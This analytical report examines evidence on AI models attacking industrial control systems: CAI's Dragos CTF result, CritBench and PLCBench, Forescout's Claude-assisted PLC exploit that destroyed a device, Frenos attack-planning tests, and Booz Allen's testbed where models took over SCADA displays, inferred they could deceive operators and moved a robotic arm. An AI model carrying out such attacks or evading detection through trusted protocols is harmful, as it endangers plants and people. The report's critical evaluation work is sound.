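CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an open-source scaffold from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how they entered it in the Dragos competition. The main model was alias1, the company's own security model, which it sells by subscription. The team occasionally added models from other companies, so the score does not reflect alias1 alone. Sometimes several agents worked at once.

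People fetched the problems, submitted the answers and gave CAI what its developers call minimal hints. In their paper, the developers describe the work as automated but "not fully autonomous", and attribute CAI's slow first hour to short problems that needed manual help. Alias Robotics nonetheless advertises on its web page *Dragos OT CTF 2025* that CAI ran in "fully automated mode". The paper's description is more credible because it is more detailed and less flattering to the product. Fetching problems and submitting answers are clerical jobs, but a small hint from an expert can determine whether a puzzle is solved, and it is hard to know how often that happened.

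CAI also read every official hint as soon as it attempted a problem. The point deductions for hints were tiny (the third-placed team lost 14 points in all), although the developers present them as a handicap. Without them, CAI might have tied for fourth place, since two human teams also solved 32 problems and lost no points. But the hints also helped. One of the developers' showcase examples is a 400-point problem about a suspicious program, which CAI solved in under seven minutes. The free hints for that problem warned players not to run the program and pointed to the right method.

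For comparison, the developers gave some of the problems to Anthropic's coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It repeatedly refused to work on them, so the results reflect the two models' safeguards more than their skill.

### From first place to sixth

The scores below, before deductions for hints, come from the leaderboard data in the developers' paper. Gr1dGuardi4ns, an Australian team, won the contest.

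| Hours since the start | CAI | Gr1dGuardi4ns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 13 | 15,100 | 17,100 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI was in first place between hours seven and eight. It solved its last problem after about 20 hours, and the developers stopped it at hour 24.

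The paper's main claim is that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the top five human teams. That figure compares CAI with the average speed of the five, one of which took more than 20 hours. CAI beat the quickest by only ten minutes, or about 3%. The comparison also depends on the threshold, since four of the five teams reached 5,000 points before CAI did, the fastest in less than half the time. CAI was first to 15,000, about 40 minutes ahead of the eventual winner, while the other four needed roughly a day. The agent was therefore quick through the middle of the contest, and part of its advantage over most teams may have come from not needing to sleep.

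Stopping halfway probably made little difference to CAI's final score, though the developers say it lowered the score. CAI had only two problems left, one of which no team solved. The other was a 1,000-point hardware problem that only the top three teams solved. CAI had already tried several approaches to it, with human assistance, and failed. Another reason the developers give for stopping is that the remaining problems needed specialised knowledge or creative insight beyond the agent's abilities.

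Dragos published only the top five places, so the evidence for CAI's sixth place comes from its developers' paper. The paper's scores for those five teams match the official ones except for the hint deductions, which is a good reason to trust the rest of its leaderboard data.

The human teams may also have used AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper about another contest, reports that players had begun to solve problems faster that used to take them a long time, and names AI assistance as the most plausible main cause. If some Dragos players also used AI, CAI was competing partly against other AI models.

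### What the problems tested

CAI solved 32 of the 34 problems and earned 92% of the available points. The categories and points below come from the developers' paper. The last column is a judgement about who would use each skill in a real attack.

| Category | Solved by CAI | Points earned | Who needs the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 8 of 8 | 5,800 of 5,800 | Mainly defenders |
| Captured ICS traffic | 5 of 5 | 3,200 of 3,200 | Both sides |
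| Reverse engineering and captured traffic | 4 of 5 | 3,000 of 3,600 | Both sides |
| ICS hardware | 3 of 4 | 2,600 of 3,600 | Both sides |
| Analysis of program files | 3 of 3 | 1,800 of 1,800 | Both sides |
| Windows event logs | 2 of 2 | 1,200 of 1,200 | Mainly defenders |
| Trivia | 4 of 4 | 800 of 800 | Neither |
| Phishing and initial access | 2 of 2 | 400 of 400 | Mainly defenders |
| Introduction | 1 of 1 | 100 of 100 | Neither |

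About 40% of CAI's points came from work that is mainly defensive, such as reconstructing an intruder's actions from logs. This includes the phishing problems, because players examined a recording of an attack that had already succeeded and did not have to deceive anyone.

Other skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. An intruder in a plant would record network traffic to learn which machines communicate and what a normal command looks like, and a defender reads the same traffic to spot abnormal commands. Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, helps defenders analyze malware. It would also help an attacker write replacement firmware, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015.

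Some of these problems had less to do with OT than their categories suggest. *251030_dragosCTF learning record*, notes by a player called cvestone, reproduces many of the problem texts, including four from the category for captured ICS traffic. In those four, players had to find the version of a computer's operating system, a message hidden in a text file and two timestamps, but never what a controller was doing. One forensic problem involved the HMI of a heating system, but players had to identify what was odd about the web browser open on it. One trivia question was how many groups threatening industrial organisations were active in 2024, which players could look up in Dragos's annual report.

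None of the problems in cvestone's incomplete copy requires a player to act on a live controller. The registration page, Dragos' *Capture the Flag 2025*, invited players to solve "defensive and forensic challenges", and none of the problem types it lists requires this either. The closest was the analysis of PLC program files, which Dragos listed only as a possibility. As far as the published material shows, players mostly studied the evidence left behind by the attackers in the story, who went through the whole attack chain.

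In Singapore that year, SUTD's *CISS 2025* (2025) used a 48-hour CTF as a qualifying round, then gave the finalists four hours on a live testbed. CAI's result at Dragos resembles a good score in that qualifying round.

### From OT knowledge to a completed attack

The developers conclude that CAI can match or exceed expert teams in the early phase of responding to an OT incident, and the forensic results give this defensive claim some support. A month later, much the same team made a claim about attack in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), writing that the Dragos result indicates autonomous agents can already find and exploit OT vulnerabilities faster than human defenders can patch them.

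The contest can't support this, because it didn't measure how fast anyone patches a system or whether CAI could break into a plant. The second paper also describes CAI's record as a 94% solve rate on "ICS-specific challenges", a figure that includes the trivia. The developers are more careful in the section on limitations, where they concede that the gap between CTF performance and operational security "remains significant", partly because contest problems are static and real adversaries adapt. They have a commercial interest in the broader claim, since the paper also promotes alias1 as a cheap way to run security agents. That is a reason to judge their conclusions separately from the scores, though not to doubt the scores themselves.

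The developers do have some evidence from real equipment. They report that in an earlier assessment of a heat-pump manufacturer's systems, CAI recovered login details and gained the ability to change heating settings remotely. They say it did this without human intervention, although the same paper also calls the assessment semi-autonomous. The systems were reachable from the internet, so CAI did not have to cross from an office network into a plant.

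*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) later measured the difference between reading about a control system and acting on one. It gave five models 81 tasks about digital substations, where protective devices communicate over a network. In 60 of the tasks, a model only had to read configuration files or recorded traffic, much as in a CTF. In the other 21, it had to interact with an emulated device, for example by opening a breaker.

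With little more than a command line, the models did much better at reading files and recorded traffic than at acting on a live device. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 96% on configuration files, 85% on recorded traffic and 60% on the live device. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, scored 81%, 90% and 26% respectively. A contest made up only of files and recordings would have made these models look far more capable of an attack than they were.

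When Keppler and colleagues also gave the models ready-made functions for the substation's protocols, scores on the live device rose to 98% for GPT-5.1 and 82% for Qwen3.5, closing most of the gap. Much of the difficulty had evidently been in composing correct messages, and a competent attacker could write software for that too. However, the device was emulated, so the models were changing a value in a program, with no power grid connected to respond.

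In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested that response by connecting four commercial PLCs to simulated processes, such as tanks and heaters, and telling five models to cause a harmful condition and maintain it for 30 seconds. Each model received the PLC's network address and a description of the process, but had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of its values mattered.

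In 98 of the 240 runs, the model failed to read any data from the PLC. It changed a value linked to the process in 137 runs, but sustained the harmful condition in only 75 of those. One goal was to fill a tank above 85% while keeping a second tank between 45% and 60%. Of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value in that process, 11 achieved the goal. The model had to hold the tanks in the wrong state while the PLC's own program kept adjusting them, unlike in a CTF, where an answer stays correct once a player has found it.

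These results also show how quickly the contest has become outdated. GPT-5.5, released about half a year after CAI's run, sustained the harmful condition in 38 of its 48 attempts, while the other four models did so between 5 and 15 times each. GPT-5.5 had not completed Cooling Tower by May 2026, but it could skip the IT steps in the test by Zhou and colleagues because they gave it a network path to the PLC.

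## Forescout and Frenos: tests of single parts of an industrial attack

In September and October 2026, two security firms published tests that each covered one part of an industrial attack. Forescout tested whether AI could help an expert adapt an existing attack program from one PLC to another. Frenos tested whether models could plan an attack on an industrial network, but didn't ask them to carry it out. Neither firm ran a full attack like those on Booz Allen's factory equipment, in which models met all eight objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

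### Adapting an exploit to a second PLC

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in a device, in this case to run the attacker's own code on it. An exploit written for one PLC rarely works unchanged on another, even if both have the same flaw, because the two arrange their code and memory differently.

Forescout's researchers had already written an exploit for one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar one. A researcher worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had the working exploit, a copy of the second PLC's built-in software, analysis tools and a connection to that PLC. It did not have the source code, or a debugger to show what was happening inside the PLC. In Forescout's earlier tests of AI, models had attacked ordinary software whose source code they could read.

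The researcher started with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked to find the known flaw, the model pointed to a different one, which may be a previously unreported vulnerability. A later session produced an exploit that did not work, but its notes helped the next session. The model then crashed the PLC, which confirmed that the known flaw affected the device.

Getting the PLC to run new code took much longer. The model followed false leads, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text it could process at once. The researcher switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a larger limit, and told it to ask for help when unsure. He or she also showed it where the flaw was in the software, then worked through parts of the code with it. Once the model understood why its code was not running, it wrote two working versions in 12 minutes. Each made the PLC send a harmless message over the network.

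Daniel dos Santos, the head of research at Forescout's lab, told the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Deciding that is a large part of the skill. The project also started from an exploit that Forescout had written, so it does not show what someone without Forescout's experience could have done with Claude.

### What the experiment cost

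The final stage cost $535.74 in model usage fees for a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Forescout's time figure excludes earlier sessions, though Cybersecurity Dive reports eight hours as the total. The dollar figure excludes the researcher's pay. By comparison, a full run at AISI's corporate network range with the same model cost about $85.

The model wrote 1.3 million tokens in that session. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* gives a price of up to $25 per million tokens for this model's output, which would come to about $33. Most of the remaining $500 probably paid for the model to reread the session record at each step. If so, each false lead made every later step slightly more expensive.

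TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* calls the method impractical for criminals but the $500 cost trivial for a state. A criminal group could probably afford that too, but it is harder to find a researcher who already knows the flaw and can tell when the model is going wrong.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. Nobody did the task without AI for comparison, so the experiment shows that an expert using the model can succeed, but not that the model helped. A fairer test would have several researchers do the same task, half of them without the model.

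The models were also several months old. Several models released since Opus 4.6 have done better on AISI's corporate network range. A newer model might need less guidance, but this experiment can't show how much less.

Many PLCs carry out any correctly formed command, so an intruder who can reach one may not need an exploit. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), US agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran, which has used the manufacturer's own configuration software to attack PLCs since at least March 2026. An exploit can give deeper control than such commands. In earlier research, Forescout adapted its original exploit to show how an intruder might defeat a movable bridge's safety system, but that took considerable expertise and effort.

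### Trial and error on a device that cannot be reset

After the exploit worked, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to extend it into an implant, a program that would let an attacker keep sending instructions to the PLC. The model tried increasingly complex versions on the device. One version overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory, and the device never worked again.

Earlier mistakes had only crashed the PLC, so the model could try again. But the only way to check a new version was to run it on the PLC, and that could destroy the device. In an office network, a model can test many of its guesses with little risk, since a wrong password usually does no harm.

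This limits what a larger token budget can achieve. Suppose that each try has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of ruining the device. If the device can be restored after every mistake, as in a range made of virtual machines, a model that keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. With a single device that can't be restored, it succeeds only half the time, however many tokens it has. If *s* is the chance of success on each try and *d* the chance of ruining the device, the overall chance of success is *s* / (*s* + *d*). The model can improve this only by making tries that are more likely to succeed or less likely to ruin the device.

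Attackers can regain some of those lost tries by buying spare devices for the private rehearsal that Assante and Lee describe. In the same example, three identical PLCs would raise the chance of success from 50% to 87.5%. But a waterworks is much harder to buy than a PLC, so attackers may not be able to test the effect on the physical process until the attack itself.

Ruining a PLC is a failure for an attacker who wants to control it, but it may be enough for one who only wants to stop a pump. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers deliberately disabled the devices that passed commands to the substations. Forescout is more immediately concerned about accidents in which a company gives an AI agent legitimate work on a physical system and the agent damages it.

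Repeated failures may also alert the plant's staff. Forescout advises operators to watch for repeated crashes and unexpected outgoing connections, since AI-written exploits may be noisy or unstable. Forescout's researchers could crash their PLC as often as they liked because no process depended on it.

### The Frenos planning study

Frenos tested models that chose the steps of an attack but did not carry them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests: 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a full plan and 576 simulated runs.

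According to the Italian news site Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, the ten models included six frontier models (the most capable ones available), two US open-weight models and two foreign ones. Frenos described the target, the attacker's initial access, the possible actions and the goal to each model, which had to connect these into a sequence. At the water utility, for example, a model might start with a staff member's account and a list of machines, and have to find a series of permitted actions that stops the pump.

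The published success rates for full plans vary enormously:

| Models | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time, and that three models "at the frontier of capabilities" succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. These are two different groups, since Key4biz lists six separate frontier models, and both sets of rates appear to use the same measure. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, which relied on Sabin's article, calls the lower figures "full success" rates, so a reader could conclude that the same three models scored 90% on a lenient measure and about 20% on a strict one.

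The arithmetic supports this reading. Six of the eight published rates match a whole number of successes out of 210 attempts, such as 195 for the best model. The other two, 18.8% and 17.9%, match 79 and 75 successes out of 420. Eight models with 210 attempts each and two with 420 each would total 2,520, the number of full plans.

If the best models each made 210 attempts, their scores have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so their order relative to one another means little. The gap between them and the other frontier models is far too large to be due to chance.

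Small differences in the quality of single decisions could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a plan needs ten correct decisions in a row, all equally difficult. A model that gets 99% of its decisions right will complete about 90% of its plans. One that gets 90% right will complete about 35%, and one that gets 74% right about 5%. Real plans differ in length and difficulty, but the example shows why a model that gives sensible answers to single questions may still be poor at planning.

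According to Yeni Şafak, Frenos thinks the gap between commercial and open-weight models points to differences in their safeguards. None of the other accounts mentions this view, and it doesn't follow from the scores. Safeguards make a model refuse, which would lower its success rate, but commercial models had the three highest rates. Refusals like Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to work on the Dragos contest problems might explain some of the low frontier scores, but the press accounts don't mention any. The gap isn't consistent either, since the best foreign open-weight model did better than three of the six frontier models.

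### What made a plan workable

Key4biz reports that Frenos counted a plan as a success if its steps led from the attacker's starting point to the goal under a simulator's rules. A simulator can include only the obstacles that its designers thought of. If it leaves out the risk of scanning a plant's network, for example, a plan that starts with a scan can still pass.

It isn't clear how many plans Frenos simulated in full. It counted 576 simulated runs but 2,520 plans, so those runs can't have included a separate one for every plan. It may have checked the rest by comparing each step with the simulator's rules.

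Frenos also reported both coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model succeeded at least once, and consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. The rate of about 90% refers to attempts. The difference between coverage and consistency matters most for the weaker models. If a model has a 30% chance on each attempt and tries every route five times, it will find a workable plan for about 83% of the routes. That may be almost as good as a reliable model for an attacker who can test plans before using them, but an attacker who can't will usually end up with a bad plan.

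Some plans failed because the models left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. At the water utility, for example, a plan might go from a staff laptop to the PLC without passing through the engineers' workstation. Another might reach the workstation but assume that an ordinary staff account can change the PLC's program. A novice might not notice such errors, but Key4biz notes that a competent person could catch and correct them.

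A model that acts on a network could also catch some of these mistakes itself, because a missing password or a blocked connection would stop it at once. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, told Sabin that a better scaffold could have given the models an advantage. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that in another firm's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models, then rivalled the leader once the testers gave it a scaffold designed for attacks. The Frenos scores may therefore underestimate what the weaker models could do with a better scaffold.

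### The gap between a plan and its execution

Frenos gave its models much of the information about the target that an attacker would normally have to discover. The models also didn't have to avoid detection, because their plans never reached a real network. The planning tests therefore don't show whether AI could help an intruder quietly map an industrial network without the time pressure that people face, as Thomas told Sabin it could.

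Steps that each take one line in a plan can also require very different amounts of work. In the Forescout experiment, running new code on the PLC took days, an expert's help and more than $500, and the attempt to build on it destroyed the device. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers opened breakers from the operator's screen using software that the companies had already installed. A 90% success rate at planning is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a successful attack unless the difficulty of each step is known.

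Multiplying the two studies' results would not give that chance either, because Frenos measured success over thousands of attempts by models working from supplied information, while Forescout reported one project in which a researcher could step in whenever the model was stuck. Neither study tested a single model that had to make a plan, carry it out and revise it when a step failed.

The two studies suggest different uses for human expertise. An expert can check a finished plan for missing steps and unjustified assumptions, which may not take long. In the PLC experiment, the researcher had to help throughout because each new obstacle depended on what had happened in the device. A good planning model could therefore save an experienced attacker time, but an inexperienced attacker might still be unable to complete the hardest step of a convincing plan.

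Neither test required much knowledge of a physical process. The PLC's messages did not affect any machinery, and Frenos supplied the goals of its attacks. According to Help Net Security, the need for process knowledge is the main thing preventing attackers from wrecking plants. It also reports that the security firm Kaspersky is concerned that industrial companies are putting their OT problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge collected there. Whether attackers do benefit depends partly on what developers do with those conversations.

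Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. Frenos sells AI-based simulated attacks on industrial networks, according to a press release from its partner Claroty (2026), so a finding that AI plans such attacks well also helps it market its product. Forescout uses its experiment to promote its own framework for automated defence, but it also published the cost, the extent of the human help and the loss of the PLC, none of which makes AI attacks look easier. Forescout named the models it tested, but Frenos did not, so other researchers cannot rerun the Frenos test on the same models or check whether newer versions do better.

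## Booz Allen's factory testbed: eight attack objectives on real equipment

On 6 October 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reported that AI models had met all eight objectives it set them in attacks on a factory network in its laboratory. In one test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The models found the equipment themselves and operated it, though people had to approve the riskier steps. Forescout's model had needed an expert's help throughout to run new code on a PLC, and Frenos's models did not interact with a network.

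### The testbed and the instructions

The testbed is in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Help Net Security reports that it contains hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and the robotic arm. The Greek technology site Infocom adds that the equipment comes from several manufacturers and that the network has corporate, intermediate and production zones. The water utility's network has roughly the same layout, with a buffer between the office and the plant.

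The models started with little information about their target. According to Help Net Security, the testers gave them only the subnet boundaries. Infocom says the testers also gave general directions, which could have helped a little or a lot, depending on how specific they were. Both report that the models had no source code or engineering documents. The models had to work out what each machine was and what it controlled, whereas Frenos had described the target to its models.

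The accounts also differ on human approval. Help Net Security writes that the models paused for approval before anything physical happened. Infocom and *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, say that people approved every exploit as well. If so, people also approved steps with no physical effect, such as breaking into an office computer. Booz Allen instructed the models to point out any danger to safety-critical equipment.

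Infocom, citing The Register, reports that Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them.

### Outcomes by stage

Help Net Security reports eight objectives. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, writes that the models met every objective across eight scenarios, so some scenarios may have had more than one objective. The outcomes in the table below come from Help Net Security and Infocom, which describe episodes from the tests without going through the objectives one by one. The rows therefore follow the stages of an attack rather than the eight objectives.

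| Stage | Reported outcome | Obstacle or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Mapped the network and linked devices to known weaknesses | The models knew the subnet boundaries in advance |
| Crossing into the plant | Reached the control zone in just over 16 minutes in one run | Firewalls, segmentation and security software delayed or blocked some actions |
| Supervision | Took over the operators' display and found a gateway with live sessions to 14 devices | The first attempt changed the wrong version of the display |
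| Electrical protection | Worked out how to pose as a device that a protective relay was trying to contact | A possible route to control, not a demonstrated one |
| Controllers and motor | Sent a stop command to a controller and a start command to a motor | The controller refused at first, and a local setting blocked the start in one run |
| Robotic arm | Gained administrator rights and made a controlled movement | People had to approve the movement |

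The relay episode shows how much a model could infer from network traffic alone. A protective relay trips a breaker when it senses an electrical fault. The model noticed that the relay was sending the same request once a second and getting no reply. It flagged the relay as safety-critical, as its instructions required, and worked out that an intruder might answer in place of the missing device. An attacker without a plant's engineering drawings has to work out what each device is for in a similar way. But recognising a relay is much easier than learning which numbered value in a PLC is a tank's upper set point, and none of the reported episodes tested the harder task.

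### Sixteen minutes to the control zone

Help Net Security observes that defenders have almost no time to step in when an intruder reaches the control zone in 16 minutes. If a security tool raises an alarm in the first minute and an analyst looks at it half an hour later, the intruder will already have been in the zone for about 15 minutes.

The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, and neither Help Net Security nor Infocom gives times for the others. The sources also differ on the starting point. In Help Net Security's account, the clock starts when the model breaches the perimeter, whereas Eurasia Review says the perimeter was already compromised when the model started. This matters because a break-in may have to wait for an employee to open an attachment, which a model cannot speed up. The 16 minutes may also include time the model spent waiting for approval, in which case an unsupervised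 model would have been faster.

Reaching the control zone completes only the first of Assante and Lee's two stages. A model found and moved the robotic arm within minutes, but in a separate test that may have started from a different point in the network. Adding the two times would therefore not give the length of an attack from the perimeter to moving machinery.

Help Net Security also says that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days to do. Dragos drew a similar conclusion about time savings based on an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom mentions a human team attacking the same testbed for comparison. A good team that found default passwords on the equipment might also have moved quickly.

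### One gateway with access to fourteen devices

In the SCADA test, a model found that one gateway (a server that passes messages between the SCADA platform and the equipment) had live sessions with 14 OT devices. These devices included every PLC the model had identified, in both of the testbed's process cells (groups of machines that each carry out part of production). The gateway had already logged in to the devices, so an intruder who controlled it could send them commands without another password.

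Such connections are a normal part of supervision, and the water utility's SCADA server would need one to each of its forty tanks. Firewall rules like those Stouffer and colleagues advise would allow this traffic, because the server and the PLCs sit in neighbouring layers. Separating the process cells also helps little if one gateway serves both. An owner could give each cell its own gateway, or let the gateway read many values but change only a few. Either measure would limit what an intruder gains from a single server, though it would be somewhat less convenient.

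The model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review points out that the model inferred this ability and did not deceive a real operator with false measurements. The model demonstrated a full-screen takeover of the display, which an operator would notice immediately. In Assante and Lee's terms, that is closer to denying the operator's view than to manipulating it.

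Attackers have already altered readings, with no reported use of AI. The group with suspected links to Iran that has attacked PLCs also changed data on HMI and SCADA displays, according to Help Net Security. Eurasia Review recommends that manufacturers keep production measurements that do not depend on the control system. For example, a gauge on the side of the tank would expose a false water-level reading.

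### Recovering from a change to the wrong display

The SCADA test also includes the most detailed example of a model recovering from a mistake. The model tried to change the control room displays by editing a version of the operator interface, but nothing on them changed.

A SCADA platform may store several versions of the same screen, such as an engineer's draft and the one in use. When the model's first edit did not appear on the operators' screens, it checked which sessions were live instead of repeating the edit, and so identified the version that the control room was using. It then prepared the change again for that version, and the change appeared on the operators' screens.

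The model had to distinguish between an edit that had failed and one that had succeeded but changed something not in use. This required some understanding of how the SCADA platform is organised, as well as the ability to write a correct command.

Conditions favoured the model. The unchanged displays gave it immediate feedback that its attempt had failed, and the mistake did no damage. Forescout's model also got clear feedback when it overwrote part of a PLC's memory, but the PLC never worked again. In a working plant, an engineer might also have noticed the altered version before the model found the right one.

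### What slowed or stopped the models

Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools (security software on individual machines) delayed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. The models often responded by changing method or looking for another route. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom mentions anyone acting on the warnings, so the tests show what these defences do by themselves. In a company, their main value may be the time they give staff to respond.

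Two other obstacles came from the equipment. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Factory motors often have this setting so that nobody in the control room can start a machine while a technician is working on it. The models met every objective, so either starting that motor was not an objective or a model started it in another way or in another run.

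A local setting protects a motor better if it is a physical switch, like the key switch on some PLCs, than if it is a value stored in the motor drive. No command over the network can change the switch, but an intruder with enough access may be able to change the stored value before trying to control the motor. A physical switch is cheap, but it only works if staff leave it in the safe position, and a plant operated remotely can't keep every motor on local control.

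Infocom reports that the models became harder to detect when they used the devices' native protocols and connections that the network already trusted. Software that looks for suspicious programs on office computers would then have little to find, because an intruder's stop command looks like an operator's. Booz Allen therefore advises owners to monitor changes to controllers and industrial functions. It also advises them to keep tested backups of controller programs and settings and to practise restoring them, which would help even if an intruder moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

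### How strong the claim is

The claim that models met all eight objectives is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A model with a 50% chance of meeting each objective on each attempt would meet all eight only about 0.4% of the time (0.5^8) if it had one attempt per objective, but with five attempts per objective it would meet each at least once about 78% of the time. Help Net Security mentions individual runs but not how many there were, so the claim could describe a very reliable attacker or one that fails half the time.

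Even meeting all eight objectives in one attempt each would not prove that a model succeeds almost every time. A model with a 70% chance on each objective would meet all eight in about one of every 17 runs through the full set. Booz Allen also used two models, and the claim that "the models" met all eight would be true even if one met five and the other met the remaining three.

Eurasia Review calls for independent replication, noting that Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the network. The firm probably has a good idea of what real plants look like, since it has carried out more than 500 OT security assessments, according to its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. But because the models completed all eight objectives, defenders learn little about which tasks are still too hard for them. Infocom reports that Booz Allen calls the results preliminary.

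Default passwords also weaken the claim. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, which Help Net Security describes as the moves of a skilled engineer. Real plants have devices with default passwords too, but Booz Allen decided which devices in its laboratory would keep them. Repeating the tests without default passwords would show how much the result depends on them. The models would still have some access, because many industrial protocols don't check who sent a command.

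Real plants expose such protocols too. Between September and November 2025, the security firm Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values over Modbus, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries, according to Help Net Security. The attempts to change values all came from one machine. Evidently, many people can reach industrial devices but few try to alter anything. An AI model that can work out which command to send might lead more of them to try.

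Requiring human approval for each exploit was a sensible precaution with a robotic arm in the room, but it makes the result harder to apply to an unsupervised attack. Approval may only have slowed the models down, or it may have helped them by blocking steps that would have crashed a controller and ruined the attack. The number of rejected requests would help to show which, but neither Help Net Security nor Infocom gives it.

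Like Frenos, Booz Allen did not name the models in its factory tests, so outsiders cannot repeat them. It discloses much more about its Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by their ability to find software flaws and attack an office network. Booz Allen (2026) names the leading models among the 30 it has tested for the index. It repeats each test and checks the results against network traffic, security logs and the attackers' transcripts. Claude Opus 5, the leading model, gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. The index covers only attacks on IT, so readers can't tell from a model's rank how it would do against a motor or a PLC.

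The index also offers evidence about who could repeat the factory attack. According to Booz Allen, every US frontier provider it tested restricts autonomous attacks, for example by making models refuse or by reserving access for authorised users. If the two unnamed models came from such providers, Booz Allen may have had access that ordinary customers lack. An attacker without that access could use GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that runs on the user's own computers. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, compared with 86 for the best US model, but it is unknown whether it could also attack industrial equipment.

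Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, although the models in its index work without additional scaffolding (software around the model). Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom describes the scaffolding in the factory tests, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the result.

Booz Allen benefits if customers fear AI attackers, because it sells OT assessments and Guile, a product designed to mislead AI attackers about the network they are in. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, which may have supplied one of the models. These interests give the company a reason to choose objectives that models can meet and to publicise its fastest run, though they don't suggest that it invented its results. The number of runs and the full list of times would therefore be especially useful.

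### What real equipment adds to a simulated range

The refused stop command and the blocked motor start are small obstacles, but a designer focused on firewalls and passwords could easily leave them out of a simulated range such as Cooling Tower. Without them, a range would make attacks on the OT side look easier than they are.

Real machinery also makes success easier to verify. In a simulation, an arm's recorded position may change even if a real arm would have stopped at a safety limit. In Booz Allen's test, the model mapped the arm's protection zones and movement limits, then moved the arm in a controlled way that anyone in the room could see.

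But moving an arm safely is a different task from damaging a product or injuring someone. Zhou and colleagues set a harder goal in this respect, because their models had to sustain a harmful condition, though only in a simulated process. Infocom notes that the consequences in a real plant would also depend on its architecture and mechanical safeguards.

Where those safeguards are weak, an intruder may not need to hold a process in a precise state. Help Net Security reports that in the previous six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

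Real equipment can also be easier to attack in a laboratory than in service. The protective relay in Booz Allen's testbed kept trying to contact a partner device that never replied, and the model based its plan on the missing replies. The partner may have been absent only because the laboratory had no use for it. In a working substation, it would probably have replied, and the model would have needed a different plan.

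## Government and military ranges with physical equipment

Governments and armed forces built their industrial ranges mainly to train defenders and test security products. At least one US government laboratory has since used its range to test an AI model as an attacker. Measuring a model's ability requires many attempts from the same starting point, and each real pump or controller makes those attempts slower, riskier and harder to repeat.

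### What real equipment adds

A real PLC can control a simulated plant. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a server calculated the water level in a simulated tank, wrote it into the PLC as if a sensor had measured it, read the PLC's command to the pump, and used it to calculate the next level. The PLC ran as it would in a real plant, with no risk of spilling water.

The early part of the attack was much harder on real PLCs. All 60 runs against a software PLC changed a value linked to the process, compared with 137 of 240 runs against four commercial PLCs. But the software PLC used a common protocol, and models read data from a real PLC with the same protocol in 58 of 60 runs. They did so in only 12 of 60 runs on each of two other PLCs, each with its own protocol, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the protocol from that of the device. Still, a range that emulates one familiar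 controller would leave out most of this difficulty.

Timing is another obstacle, because a process responds to a command after a delay and then keeps changing. Of the 115 runs in which the model held the process in an abnormal state for five seconds, 40 did not achieve the full goal, which had to be sustained for 30 seconds. Safety limits can also narrow the range that achieves the goal. In a heating process, the goal was to keep the temperature above 130°C, but the PLC's program forced cooling above 135°C. Of the 36 runs that changed a relevant value in that process, 20 achieved the goal.

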